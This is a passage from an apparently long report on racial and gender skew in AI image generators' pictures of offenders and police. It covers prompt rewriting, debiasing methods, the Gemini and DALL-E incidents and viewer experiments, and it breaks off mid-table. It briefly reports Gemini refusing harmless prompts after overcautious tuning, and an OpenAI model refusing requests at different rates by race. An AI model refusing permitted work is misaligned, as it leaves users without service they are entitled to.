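where r is the fraction of prompts rewritten, t is the share among rewritten prompts and d is the default. With these invented numbers, it is 0.5 × 33% + 0.5 × 80%, or about 57%.

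That 57% is an average across the scenes that the rewriter recognises and those it misses. A recognised scene has a 33% chance of showing a dark-skinned offender, while a missed scene keeps the original 80% chance. An auditor who tested only recognised wordings would conclude that the skew was gone. The company can't compensate by lowering the target, because even a target of zero would leave the overall share at 40%.

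The formula also assumes that the generator follows the added words. If it drew a dark-skinned person in one of every five pictures that were supposed to show lighter skin, the share would be 47% even with every prompt rewritten. Generators sometimes ignore such words. In Dai and colleagues' test, Qwen-Image often did so when a request went against a stereotype.

### Four language models rewrite "a thug"

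In *Using LLMs as prompt modifier to avoid biases in AI image generators*, Peinl (2025) had ChatGPT, Claude, Llama and Mistral rewrite 41 prompts for three generators: Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, Flux.1 dev and a version of Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL). Each language model first analysed which biases a prompt might trigger, and could then write a different prompt for each of four pictures.

For "a thug", SDXL drew four Black faces that resembled police photographs. After Mistral rewrote the prompt, SDXL drew four white men. ChatGPT's rewriting led to more variety, with a woman in gang-style clothes, a biker, a masked graffiti sprayer and a hooded man in an alley. Rewriting worked less well for "terrorist". ChatGPT wrote a single prompt that avoided an Arab-looking man but added no variety, and three of Claude's four prompts did not produce meaningful pictures. Even without rewriting,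 Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux had drawn the terrorist in a mask that hid his face. Four pictures are far too few to estimate a rate, but they show that the choice of language model can completely change who appears as the thug.

For job prompts, rewriting raised the share of non-white people in Stable Diffusion 3.5's pictures from 25% to between 48% and 57%. Roughly 40% of US residents are Hispanic or non-white, so rewriting overcorrected relative to the US population, though the share would still be too low relative to the world population.

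Peinl argues that diversity shouldn't mean showing women as criminals more often than the statistics support, and cites 5.6% as women's share of German prisoners. One of ChatGPT's four thugs was a woman, which is a much higher share, but with four pictures the smallest possible share above zero is 25%.

The rewriting also had side effects. Some rewrites turned one person into "a diverse group". The generators cut off a few long rewrites at 77 tokens (words or word fragments), which could remove the words meant to correct the skew. With detailed prompts, the language models often changed things the user had asked for, such as a soldier's gun. Rewriting with the largest language models would slow generation considerably, though small ones needed less than a second.

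### Target-based prompting

Nizam and Davis ran the most direct test of rewriting on crime prompts. Their software lets users declare the demographic mix they want. GPT-4o looks up demographic figures for the role in the prompt and returns proportions, sources and a confidence score. The software then divides the N pictures the user wants among prompts that each name one group, so that group i, with a target share of qᵢ, gets about qᵢ × N pictures.

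For "a person suspected of a crime" and "a person with a criminal record", the researchers decided against using arrest figures because those partly reflect policing. The software instead fell back on an equal split across the six Fitzpatrick skin types, or eight or nine pictures per type in a set of 50.

They measure the remaining skew as

alignment error = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)²,

where pᵢ is group i's actual share. For most results they combine the six skin types into light (I–II), medium (III–IV) and dark (V–VI), with a target of a third each. A perfect match scores 0, and a set in which everyone falls into one group scores 0.67. The invented generator above would score 0.33 if the other 20% of its offenders were split evenly between light and medium.

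One test ran the crime prompts on Realistic Vision v5.1, a version of Stable Diffusion, and generated 50 ordinary and 50 targeted pictures per prompt. The ordinary pictures leaned toward skin types IV–VI. In the targeted pictures, every type came within 2 percentage points of its 16.7% target, a difference of only one or two pictures. The generator must therefore have produced the requested shade nearly every time, unless errors cancelled out. This precision is surprising because a change in lighting can move a face from one type to the next, and the test would be worth repeating with more pictures.

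So naming a skin tone could override a criminal stereotype in this model. But the software rewrote every prompt, so the test doesn't cover scenes that a commercial rewriter would miss. The other three models in the study, SDXL Turbo, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and DALL-E 2, received only job prompts. All four models are old by 2026 standards, and newer systems may respond differently.

"Police officer" was one of ten moderate-status jobs in the study. Without a fix, that group averaged 33% Type II and 18% Types V–VI. These averages also include nurses and librarians, so they do not show the default for police officers.

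### Why EntiGen and ITI-GEN overshot

Nizam and Davis also compared their method with three earlier ones on the 30 job prompts. EntiGen comes from *How well can Text-to-Image Generative Models understand Ethical Natural Language Interventions?* (2022), which found that adding phrases such as "irrespective of gender" to prompts could make pictures more diverse without retraining. ITI-GEN learns from example photographs. *Reproducibility Study of "ITI-GEN"* (2024) explains that the method uses CLIP to compare pictures with text and trains extra pieces of prompt to represent each group. *Fair Diffusion* (2023) introduced a method of the same name that steers the picture as it is generated, without changing the prompt.

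| Method | High-status jobs | Moderate-status jobs | Low-status jobs | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target-based | 0.023 | 0.027 | 0.039 | 0.030 |
| Fair Diffusion | 0.077 | 0.009 | 0.170 | 0.086 |
| No fix | 0.179 | 0.122 | 0.087 | 0.129 |
| ITI-GEN | 0.344 | 0.274 | 0.388 | 0.335 |
| EntiGen | 0.305 | 0.294 | 0.535 | 0.378 |

On average, EntiGen and ITI-GEN left the pictures further from an equal split than no fix did. With EntiGen, 78% of people in high-status jobs and 93% of those in low-status jobs had dark skin, against a target of 33%. Target-based prompting had the lowest average error, although Fair Diffusion did better on moderate-status jobs.

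Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. The skin-tone shares for high-status jobs imply a default error of at least 0.22, but the table lists 0.179, and several improvement percentages for DALL-E 2 don't match the error values listed beside them. The differences between methods are mostly too large for these inconsistencies to matter.

Nizam and Davis attribute the overshoot to how people write captions. Captions often mention dark skin but rarely mention light skin, which is already the model's default for high-status roles. Asking for dark skin therefore has a much stronger effect than asking for light skin.

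This explanation is plausible but incomplete. Their own method also asks for light skin, and those requests evidently worked on the crime prompts, where the default was dark. EntiGen's original phrases don't name a skin tone, and ITI-GEN relies on photographs. Perhaps any reference to skin colour pushes these models toward dark skin, because captions seldom mention the colour of white people. That would fit the Sora result, where a general instruction to avoid stereotypes made security guards lean Black. Target-based prompting may avoid the problem because it makes one specific request per picture instead of a general request for diversity.

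### Methods that change the model or its sampling

Changing the generator or the way it forms a picture could in principle avoid missed prompts, since no rewriter has to recognise which prompts to change. Outsiders can't use these methods on closed products, because the methods require access to the model's internals.

Fair Diffusion steers an image away from one trait and toward another during denoising. In Nizam and Davis's test, it worked well for moderate-status jobs but nearly doubled the error for low-status ones. They think the steering reinforced an existing default toward dark skin in images of low-status jobs. Offender prompts that default to dark skin could have the same problem.

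Kang, Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *FairGen*, report that Fair Diffusion also copes poorly with complex prompts. Their alternative changes the noise estimate at each step:

new estimate = γ × ordinary estimate + (1 − γ) × s × (estimate for "a male X" − estimate for "a female X")

Here γ sets how closely the picture follows the ordinary path, and s is +1 or −1 depending on which gender the picture should show. FairGen sets s using a memory of the pictures it has already generated for similar prompts. Earlier methods chose at random, which gives the right mix only on average. With a 50% target, random choice assigns women to three or fewer of ten pictures about one time in six. Kang and colleagues cut gender bias in Stable Diffusion 2 by 68.5%. Existing methods did much worse on the 2,000-prompt benchmark they built, which includes criminal justice, than on simpler tests.

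Fine-tuning changes the model permanently. Shen, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness*, trained a generator with a penalty for any gap between the mix of people it produced and a chosen target. The target can be an unequal split. In one test they aimed for 75% young and 25% old people while also balancing gender and race.

### Does the fix hold for new prompts?

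A fine-tuned model can still produce skewed results on some prompts. In *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search*, Plitsis, Bouritsas and colleagues (2025) tested a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 fine-tuned with Shen and colleagues' method. They compared its results on Shen and colleagues' short job prompts with those on new job prompts from a language model. An equal split across the four racial categories would give each group 25%.

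| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | White, original test prompts | White, new prompts | Black, original test prompts | Black, new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 77% | 76% | 10% | 6% |
| Fine-tuned | 28% | 48% | 23% | 13% |

The skew had almost disappeared on the original prompts, but on the new ones, fine-tuning closed about half of the gap for white people and a little over a third of the gap for Black people. The results on the original prompts therefore overstated how much fine-tuning had corrected the model.

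Plitsis and colleagues also built a program that searches for neutral-sounding prompts that produce the most lopsided results. For the fine-tuned model, it found prompts that averaged 76% men, compared with 49% on the original test prompts. Because the program looks for the worst cases, this figure doesn't show how often ordinary users would see such lopsided results. The results for the new prompts are more relevant to everyday use, but they concern jobs, not crime.

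The same test would work on a commercial rewriter. An auditor could compare "a burglar" with "someone prising open a back door at 3 a.m.", which describes the act without using a role word for the offender. If role words trigger the rewriter, it may well leave the second prompt unchanged.

### Switching the rewriter off

If a company let auditors bypass its prompt rewriter, they could run the same prompts with and without it and attribute any difference to the rewriting. Outsiders can approximate this by giving the original and revised texts to an open generator that has no rewriter.

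*Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* tested the effect of prompt rewriting by giving revised prompts from GPT-Image-1.5, collected in April 2026, to two open generators, SDXL Lightning and Flux 2 Dev. The added text made the pictures more stereotyped, putting pubs and cobblestones in British scenes and kangaroos in Australian ones. Twenty of the study's 280 basic prompts concern policing and crime, but this result covers national stereotypes across all topics, not who appears as a criminal. The same procedure would work for race, though OpenAI's own generator might respond differently to the same words.

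Some newer generators use a language model as the text encoder. Its system prompt directly affects the numbers that the generator receives, so there is no rewritten prompt to inspect. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (Park, An and colleagues, 2025; a different team from the one that studied comics and video) compared four such models with four that use older encoders. The models that use language models were more skewed on average. They also followed prompts more accurately and differ from the older designs in many other ways, so this comparison alone can't identify the cause.

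A better test is to remove the system prompt from the same model. When Park and colleagues did this, the measured link between neutral job titles and gender weakened, and the pictures became less skewed. They then had the language model write a new system prompt for each request, with instructions to vary only the traits the user had left open. This method, FairPro, reduced the skew further without changing the generator, and barely affected how well the pictures matched their prompts.

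The language layer can hide a skew in the generator or add one of its own, so switching it off doesn't always reveal a worse default.

### Scenes with several roles

As with video, a cast can be balanced overall while its roles still follow a stereotype. For example, a rewriter that adds "people of diverse backgrounds" to a prompt for a robbery scene doesn't specify who holds the gun.

*Generative AI May Reinforce Social Biases in Software Engineering Education* (2026) tested GPT Image 2 and Imagen 4 and found that both drew more diverse people in group pictures than in single portraits. Most group pictures mixed several skin tones. An auditor who tested only group pictures could miss a skew in single portraits.

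*The Male CEO and the Female Assistant* (2024) tests DALL-E 3 by prompting it for two people of different rank in one picture and comparing the results with pictures of one person. An auditor could use the same design with an officer and a suspect, or a robber and a shopkeeper, and record who is shown in each role.

A possible fix is to give each person a separate target. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) describes software that finds the area each person occupies and steers only that area. It can make one nurse a Black man and the next an Asian woman. Without steering, the generator consistently depicted sheriffs as white men, however many people were in the picture. This is among the most direct evidence on how a generator depicts police, but it comes from inspecting sample pictures, and the construction workers were also white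 men. The examples show groups of people with the same job, so they don't test whether the method works when one person is the offender and another the victim.

### Expression, clothing and setting

Nizam and Davis say that naming a group in the prompt could unintentionally change the setting, clothing or expression, but they did not measure such side effects and leave the question to future work. Counting suspects by race would not detect these changes. For example, half of a generator's suspects might be white, but the white ones might wear suits in an office while the Black ones scowl in an alley.

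In *Mitigate One, Skew Another?*, Shukla, Chinchure and colleagues (2025) applied ITI-GEN to 26 job prompts in Stable Diffusion 1.4, correcting one trait at a time. The eight traits included gender, age, ethnicity, clothing, emotion and environment. Correcting one trait worsened the skew in another in over 29% of cases.

They measure this kind of effect by how far the pictures are from the target mix:

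sensitivity = distance for trait B before correcting trait A − distance for trait B afterwards

A negative value means that correcting A made B worse. For athletes, adding ethnic variety had a sensitivity of −0.40 for gender because the South Asian athletes were mostly men. The sign can also depend on the target. When Shukla and colleagues changed the target from an equal split to the mix in 48 real photographs of programmers, the effect of varying clothing in one model changed from +0.88 to −0.79 because real programmers mostly dress informally.

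Adding one demographic word to a prompt can also narrow the other traits of the people depicted. Park and colleagues found that the prompt "a female civil engineer" often produced white women with blonde hair. A rewriter that added "female" to "a burglar" might unintentionally change the burglar's race or age.

*FairQueue* (2024) reports that the prompt tokens ITI-GEN learns from photographs also pick up unrelated features of those photographs, and that these distort the early denoising steps. In Shukla and colleagues' tests, about 7% of ITI-GEN's pictures contained no recognisable person, compared with 1% when they reworded the prompt instead.

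### The factuality tax

Diversity injection can also make pictures of real events inaccurate, as users of Google's Gemini noticed in 2024. In *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) measured this using 756 pairs, each made up of a historical event and a group of people who took part in it. They prompted DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2.0 with each pair, with and without an instruction such as "from diverse racial groups". Software then checked, for each of seven racial groups, whether the picture correctly included or omitted it.

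For race, DALL-E 3's accuracy fell from 65% to about 57%. The pictures already showed an average of 1.3 more racial groups than had really been present, and the instructions raised that average to 2.1. Some of the extra groups may be labelling errors, since software often confuses similar groups. The original figure may also include the effects of OpenAI's own rewriting.

The headline 182% increase in divergence from real diversity overstates the change. It is the average of a 57% increase for race and a 307% increase for gender, and the gender figure is large mainly because it started near zero. The gender results are also less reliable than the race results because one row is identical for both models on all four measures, which is probably a copying error.

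Wan and colleagues also tested a remedy in which a language model reads relevant Wikipedia passages and adds the facts to the prompt. This raised race accuracy to about 69%, slightly higher than with no diversity instruction. A rewriter can therefore vary invented people and still depict historical figures accurately, but only if it recognises that the prompt describes a real event. Peinl's four language models mostly did this for kings and Vikings, although Mistral made three of four kings of England women. A little-known real arrest or trial would be harder to recognise, and viewers would be less likely to notice demographic errors in the image.

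### Making the target visible

Defenders of rewriting can reply that the method doesn't require secrecy and that companies choose it. Nizam and Davis's software saves the original prompt, every rewritten version, the target, the confidence score and the sources. Anyone with those records can object to the target itself, which isn't possible when a preference is encoded in a model's weights.

Such records would also supply the numbers missing from the worked example. The share of prompts without a rewrite shows how many scenes the rewriter missed, and comparing each request with its picture shows how often the generator produced what was requested. A company could publish both figures for crime prompts without revealing anything about individual users.

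A visible target can still be wrong or hard to check. GPT-4o may return bad statistics, and a user could choose a target to exclude a group. Racial targets are also difficult to verify from skin tone, so Nizam and Davis calculate an alignment error only when the target is a mix of skin tones. In one deliberately extreme test, they set a target of 80% Black people for high-status jobs. Of the 50 pictures, 43 showed the darkest skin type and none showed the next two darkest types, so the generator gave nearly all of the Black people the same very dark skin, which a record of the racial target alone would not reveal.

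Outside checks also depend on companies keeping the revised prompts available. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* was also going to include xAI's system, but xAI withdrew access to its revised prompts.

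## What happened when products adopted these fixes

In July 2022, OpenAI began correcting demographic defaults in the image generator DALL-E 2. The correction applied when a prompt described a person without giving a race or gender, as in "firefighter". According to OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*, the aim was for pictures of people to reflect the diversity of the world's population more accurately. That benchmark is odd for images of crime, because about 60% of people live in Asia. A generator that met it would draw mostly Asian burglars and police officers, whatever country the user had in mind.

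OpenAI disclosed only that the technique worked "at the system level". It also reported that users became 12 times more likely to say the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds. It didn't give the starting rate, so the figure could mean a rise from 1% to 12% or from 8% to 96%.

Users soon worked out part of the mechanism. Richard Zhang of Adobe Research gave DALL-E 2 the unfinished prompt "a person holding a sign that says". According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, he got a Black woman holding a sign that read "BLACK". A similar prompt for pixel art produced a woman with a sign reading "FEMALE". The likely explanation is that OpenAI's software had added those words to the end of the prompts and the generator had treated them as the text for the sign. These tests can't show how often the software added words, or for which roles.

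The correction may rarely have affected pictures of offenders. According to the summary in the *DALL·E 2 Prompt Engineering Guide* (2022), DALL-E 2's content policy banned pictures of drug use, theft, vandalism and other illegal activities, so users who followed it could ask for a police officer but not for someone committing a burglary.

OpenAI also found that filtering graphic and explicit pictures out of its training data as a safety measure sometimes led its models to generate fewer images of women. Its *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes a technique to compensate. Filtering out violent pictures could similarly change the mix of offenders and victims that a model learns from.

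### DALL-E 3's rewriter

OpenAI explained much more about prompt rewriting for DALL-E 3 in its *DALL·E 3 System Card* (October 2023), which covers the product's risks and safety tests. In an early trial, the people in users' pictures were mostly white, young and female. OpenAI then changed ChatGPT's instructions so that the prompts it wrote for DALL-E 3 described more varied people.

OpenAI scored several versions of the rewriter on how well they produced the behaviour it wanted. The original instructions scored 60.8 and the new ones 64.0. Passing the prompt through a second language model as well raised the score to as much as 77.1. OpenAI cited speed, performance and user experience in releasing the 64.0 version, which achieved about a fifth of the best version's improvement over the original.

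The rewriter sometimes added people where none belonged. For example, it added a Filipino man and a white woman to a prompt about tiny potato kings. A bigger problem for crime scenes is that a word describing one person can change how another is depicted. In OpenAI's example, a prompt for a picture of two musicians gave only the guitarist's race, and changing it from "Asian" to "African" also changed the violinist's apparent race. Describing an arresting officer as Asian could change the suspect's apparent race in the same way.

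How much the rewriter changed a prompt also depended on the prompt's wording. Baum and Villasenor (2024), in *Rendering misrepresentation*, tested DALL-E 3 in March and April 2024 and read the expanded prompts. The rewriter changed "a group of rich people" to "a diverse group" but usually added no mention of diversity to "rich people". Even with "a group of", slightly fewer than half of 20 pictures showed some variety. For "a successful person", none of the 20 expanded prompts mentioned ethnicity, gender or age, and all 20 pictures showed a young white man. If the same pattern held for crime, "a group of robbers" would produce more varied pictures than "a robber".

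### The Gemini suspension

Google's Gemini app began generating pictures of people in early February 2024, using the Imagen 2 model. Within three weeks, users were sharing its pictures of Black Vikings and of Second World War German soldiers who were Black or Asian. The soldiers were a particularly bad failure because the software had put Black people in the uniform of a regime that persecuted them. Some users accused Google of anti-white bias, according to the Associated Press' *Google says its AI image generator would sometimes overcompensate for diversity*. Google suspended the feature on February 22 and apologised the next day.

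Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, apologized in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024) and gave two causes for the errors. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had not accounted for prompts where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts.

Raghavan did not explain whether the tuning had changed the model, its instructions or the users' prompts, and he gave no error rates. Either prompt rewriting or fine-tuning could have produced the Black German soldiers, so the episode is poor evidence for preferring one method. In a memo quoted by Michigan Public (2024), Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, promised updated product guidelines, a better launch process and more testing. Meta's Imagine AI drew similar criticism for racially varied pictures of the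 US Founding Fathers.

A later Google model had nearly the opposite problem. In Balestri's January 2026 test, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image generated 1,600 pictures from "a person" and similar prompts, and none showed a Black person. A working diversity correction seems unlikely to produce that result. Google may have dropped the correction, or applied one only in the Gemini app and not in the version Balestri tested.

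### AlgorithmWatch's test on politicians

AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated systems, ran a larger test for hidden corrections. It generated 8,700 pictures from mid-March to mid-April 2024, as Kayser-Bril reports in *Image Generators Are Trying to Hide Their Biases*. The prompts, written in English and German, placed named German candidates for the European Parliament in neutral scenes, such as giving a speech to a crowd. The team ran the prompts on DALL-E 3, Stable Diffusion XL 1.0 and Midjourney 6.

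The evidence that DALL-E 3 rewrote prompts comes from its developer interface, which returned the revised text. The ordinary interface did not show this text to users. A German prompt about the candidate Hannah Neumann became an English one about "a blonde female politician". A seven-word prompt about Martin Häusling became a long description of a white man at dinner with a Middle Eastern woman, a Black woman, a Hispanic man and a South Asian man.

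In the Häusling prompt, the rewriter made the main character white and put all the diversity among the guests. A count of everyone at the table would not show this difference.

According to the article's headline, the companies' fixes make the biases worse. Kayser-Bril mainly objects that companies hide the correction from users while stereotypes persist. Women politicians consistently appeared young, white and thin. DALL-E 3 was the only generator whose rewriting the team could observe, and it seemed to produce the most stereotyped pictures. Some names also led to pictures of angry people who looked close to violence, possibly because of an anti-Muslim bias.

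There is good evidence that companies hid the changes, but only weak evidence that the changes made matters worse. The team deliberately did not count race, gender or age because it considered them too hard to judge reliably. It also had no DALL-E 3 images made without prompt rewriting, and those might have been even more stereotyped. Kayser-Bril acknowledges that the companies had made some progress on diversity.

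### Black slave traders in Midjourney

A test of Midjourney produced a reversal like Gemini's, but probably for a different reason. Three researchers describe it in *When a black viking meets a black slave trader*, published in Africa Is a Country. Around August 2023, they ran the prompts "British slave trader" and "British slave owner" a hundred times each on Midjourney 5.2. The traders were Black in 96 pictures and the owners in 81, and the pictures of owners often included sexualised slaves in the background. The people who ran and profited from the British slave trade were overwhelmingly white, so most of the pictures showed the perpetrators as the same race as their victims.

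Diversity injection is a poor fit for these numbers, though it could in theory produce them. Software that picked at random from five racial groups would make about 20 in a hundred traders Black, and the rest would include Asian and Latino people. To make 96 of them Black, it would have to add "Black" almost every time.

A learned association explains the numbers better. Pictures captioned with the word "slave" presumably show enslaved Black people far more often than British merchants, so the word could lead the generator to draw Black faces even when it describes the trader's business. The traders also wore chains that looked like both jewellery and restraints, as though the generator had merged the trader with the enslaved person. The other prompts that went wrong contained similar cues. "British Empire colonizes Africa" produced Black colonisers, and in Midjourney 6.0 "King Leopold II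 of Belgium colonizes Congo" produced a Black Leopold.

Running "British merchant" on the same version as a control would help settle the question. If it produced mostly white people, the word "slave" would be the likely cause, whereas a wide mix would make injection more plausible. The researchers don't report such a control, and they interpret the pictures mainly as continuing colonial stereotypes.

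The problem could affect any prompt that describes an offender by the victim. For example, a request for "a man who attacked a mosque" might produce a man who looks Muslim. Adding diversity terms would not reliably fix this, because the generator would have confused the offender with the victim.

### Varied teenagers who otherwise look alike

Even when a correction makes the people in generated images racially diverse, they may be nearly identical in other ways. Gustav Westberg of Örebro University and Gunhild Kvåle of the University of Agder studied DALL-E 3's pictures of teenagers, using general prompts such as "create images of teenagers" and prompts the system wrote itself. Örebro University's *Study of AI images* reports that the teenagers were always ethnically diverse, but they were also always slim, attractive and happy, and all seemed upper-middle class. When the researchers asked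 for more varied body types, the teenagers were still all slim.

These pictures would score well in an audit that counted only race. The researchers think OpenAI increased the ethnic variety in response to earlier criticism, which would explain why variety in body type and class did not also improve. Similarly, a generator could vary the race of its burglars but still make every one of them a muscular young man in a hoodie, which might leave viewers with a stereotype about age and class.

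The university's account doesn't include the number of pictures, and "always" is a strong claim about a program that generates images from random noise. The pattern is still believable because Westberg and Kvåle got the same result with both kinds of prompt.

### OpenAI's figures for GPT-4o

In March 2025, OpenAI moved image generation into GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. ChatGPT had previously sent prompts to DALL-E 3. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) compares the two systems on under-specified prompts, with 20 pictures per prompt. These are the results for prompts about one person.

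| Measure | DALL-E 3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| White | 90% | 67% |
| Black | 0% | 19% |
| Other racial groups | 10% | 14% |
| Men | 86% | 79% |
| Light skin | 90% | 59% |
| Prompts that produced more than one race | 52% | 85% |
| Prompts that produced more than one gender | 35% | 46% |

GPT-4o's images were more varied on every measure. But the test for "more than one race" is easy to pass, since 19 white people and one Black person are enough. Both systems drew people with very dark skin less than 1% of the time.

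The averages also hide strong defaults for individual prompts. For 54% of prompts, GPT-4o showed the same gender in all 20 pictures. If every prompt had produced its overall mix of 79% men, only about 1% would have done so. Most prompts had a nearly fixed gender, and the overall mix came largely from combining prompts that leaned in different directions. "A burglar" could have an equally fixed default without changing the average much. The example prompts OpenAI gives are "a happy person", "a doctor" and "three construction workers", and none of them describes a crime role.

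The DALL-E 3 column helps to explain why the criminals in Cordero and colleagues' study were mostly white. OpenAI ran DALL-E 3 through ChatGPT, so the people in its test were 90% white even after any prompt rewriting. Baum and Villasenor's results for "successful person" suggest that the rewriter often made no demographic changes when a prompt asked for one person. Most of the whiteness of DALL-E 3's criminals therefore probably came from the image generator. Those criminals were 68% white, a lower share than in OpenAI's test, but the prompts and raters differed, so it is unclear whether the word "criminal" had any effect.

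### What developers disclose in 2026

OpenAI's system cards for its 2026 image models contain no results on race, gender or age. The *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, released in April, and the *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), released in September, both concentrate on whether the software blocks prohibited pictures. Users therefore have less information about who appears by default than they had for GPT-4o, although the newer models produce more realistic people.

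The cards give some idea of how OpenAI treats crime prompts. For version 2.5, the company wrote difficult prompts meant to produce pictures that break its rules. In the category for violent and nonviolent wrongdoing, the main model turned 86.9% of them into acceptable pictures, the safeguards blocked 10.2%, and the remaining 2.9% produced pictures that broke the rules. In the violence and gore category, the safeguards blocked 16.3%. An ordinary request for "a burglar" should be blocked less often than these prompts. OpenAI had already relaxed its rules with GPT-4o, which could generally show violence in artistic, creative or fictional scenes.

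OpenAI allows most crime prompts and blocks some, but it hasn't said whether it varies the people depicted. The thinking mode in Images 2.0, which reasons about a request before drawing, can turn a prohibited request into a safe one, and this might change the people as well as the act. OpenAI's system cards also don't break down blocked requests by the race of the person in the prompt, even though Datta and colleagues found large racial differences in refusals from an earlier OpenAI model.

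Google's recent cards for still-image models are similar. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025) and *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026) list hate speech and dangerous content among the things Google's policies aim to prevent. They also advertise "historically accurate scenes", a notable claim after the Gemini suspension, but give no figures on who appears by default. Google has since released Nano Banana 2.1, whose card dates from October 2026, according to Google DeepMind's *Model cards*.

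Google disclosed more about video. Google DeepMind's *Veo 3 Model Card* says that Veo 3 seems to favour lighter skin when the prompt doesn't specify race. Google's testers also found a risk that certain words would bring up particular demographic groups for no good reason. Such an association could give a crime word a racial default, but the card's summary of the tests doesn't name the words.

Midjourney does not appear to publish system cards. Neither Midjourney nor OpenAI answered AlgorithmWatch's questions in 2024, and a spokesperson for Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, mentioned only "a number of mitigations".

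### The developers' case for correction

Developers argue that when a prompt doesn't specify who to depict, the software still has to depict someone, so without correction the training data determines who appears. For DALL-E 3, that would have meant mostly white and young people for users worldwide. After the Gemini failure, Raghavan similarly argued that someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want them all to have one ethnicity. Users who want a particular person can still ask for one.

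OpenAI says that no single demographic mix is correct, and it accepts that its choices may not match the population of any real place. Its own test suggests that a model can show more variety without becoming less accurate, which is a fair argument against the view that the Gemini failure was unavoidable. On prompts with a known answer, such as "the founding fathers", GPT-4o showed the expected people 97% of the time, compared with 92% for DALL-E 3, and its images were also more varied on open prompts.

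The argument is convincing for doctors and football players, where showing a wider range of people has few obvious downsides. It is weaker for offenders, because a general push for diversity can add dark-skinned burglars even where the default already shows too many. Sun and colleagues warned that instructions to avoid stereotypes may worsen bias in Sora's videos of jobs stereotypically associated with Black people, such as postal worker and janitor. OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024) concedes that overcorrections "can be equally harmful". A developer could address this by setting separate targets for offenders, officers and victims, but neither OpenAI nor Google describes any in these documents.

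## Experiments on people who view crime images

Companies that correct demographic defaults assume that who appears in generated pictures influences viewers. An experiment can test this by showing different pictures to randomly assigned groups and comparing their answers afterwards. Three outcomes matter for crime: who viewers think commits it, how they feel about a racial group or about punishment, and how they judge a particular suspect. These can change separately. A viewer might come to believe that a larger share of burglars are Black without wanting longer sentences, or might find one Black suspect more believable as a burglar without changing their estimate of the share nationally.

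The best-known experiments on crime used television news. Experiments with generated images have mostly concerned jobs.

### Suspects in television news

In *Prime Suspects* (2000), the most influential of the news experiments, Gilliam and Iyengar showed people in Los Angeles a local newscast. They digitally altered the suspect's photograph in a crime story so that some viewers saw a Black man and others saw a white man with the same features. Other viewers saw the story without a suspect, or a newscast with no crime story. Among white viewers, seeing the Black suspect increased support for punitive approaches to crime and worsened attitudes toward African Americans. Black viewers showed neither effect.

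The two versions differed only in the suspect's apparent race, so that probably caused the difference in results. But both outcomes the experiment measured were attitudes. It also compared one Black suspect with one white suspect, whereas a skewed image generator changes how often viewers see suspects of each race.

Memory errors hint at the first outcome, beliefs about who commits crime. In Gilliam and Iyengar's experiment, over 60% of people who saw no suspect later remembered one, and about 70% of those people remembered him as Black. These viewers already had expectations about offenders, so a generator that draws a Black suspect may confirm a belief more often than create one. In *Race and Crime in the News*, Oliver and Fonash (2002) tested whom white participants mistook for the suspects in news stories. Participants wrongly identified Black people more often than white people when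 the crime was violent, but not when it was nonviolent. The errors did not vary with participants' reported racial attitudes, so the effect doesn't seem to be confined to people who express prejudice openly.

Skin tone may matter as well as race. Travis Dixon and Keith Maddox (2005) varied both in a television crime story. Heavy viewers of television news reported more emotional discomfort after seeing a dark-skinned Black suspect than after seeing a white one, and participants in general found the dark-skinned suspect more memorable. Neither discomfort nor memorability is a judgement of guilt. In *Colorism and Criminality*, Barideaux, Crossby and Crosby designed an experiment closer to that judgement, varying whether the offender is a light-skinned Black, dark-skinned Black or white person and whether the crime is white-collar or blue-collar. Varying the crime is useful because viewers may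 expect different people to commit fraud and robbery.

Dixon's later experiments come closest to imitating a skewed set of pictures. According to the University of Illinois, his team told students they were in a study of memory for the news and randomly assigned them to one of four versions. The suspects were mostly Black in one version, mostly white in another, and unidentified in a third. The fourth had no crime story. Each suspect's photograph appeared for three seconds. Dixon called the studies "direct experimental evidence that crime news coverage contributes to racial stereotyping".

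The most useful comparison for image generators is between the mostly Black and mostly white versions. A difference between the mostly Black version and the non-crime story is harder to interpret, because any crime news might make people more punitive. The students had little reason to doubt that the suspects were guilty, since the timing of the photographs implied it. A picture labelled as an illustration of "a burglar" doesn't imply that anyone is guilty, and viewers may discount it.

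These studies support one another, but they used different stories and measured different outcomes. Some expected effects also did not appear. Gilliam and Iyengar did not find one among Black viewers, and Oliver and Fonash did not find one for nonviolent crimes. The evidence that a suspect's race can affect white viewers' attitudes is stronger than the evidence for any particular size of effect.

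### Generated financial managers

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Tali Sharot and Moshe Glickman prompted Stable Diffusion 2.1 for headshots of a financial manager, and 85% of the pictures showed white men. Their experiment with the generated pictures had 100 participants and did not concern crime.

In each of 100 trials, participants saw photographs of six real people, one from each combination of two genders and three races, and chose the person most likely to be a financial manager. They then looked at the AI-generated images of managers, three at a time for 1.5 seconds, and repeated the task. A control group saw abstract fractal patterns instead.

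| Person chosen | Before AI pictures | After AI pictures | Before fractals | After fractals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White man | 32.4% | 38.2% | 28.4% | 27.3% |
| White woman | 14.9% | 14.4% | 15.6% | 15.4% |
| Asian man | 14.7% | 14.6% | 12.0% | 11.2% |
| Asian woman | 20.2% | 17.1% | 20.5% | 19.7% |
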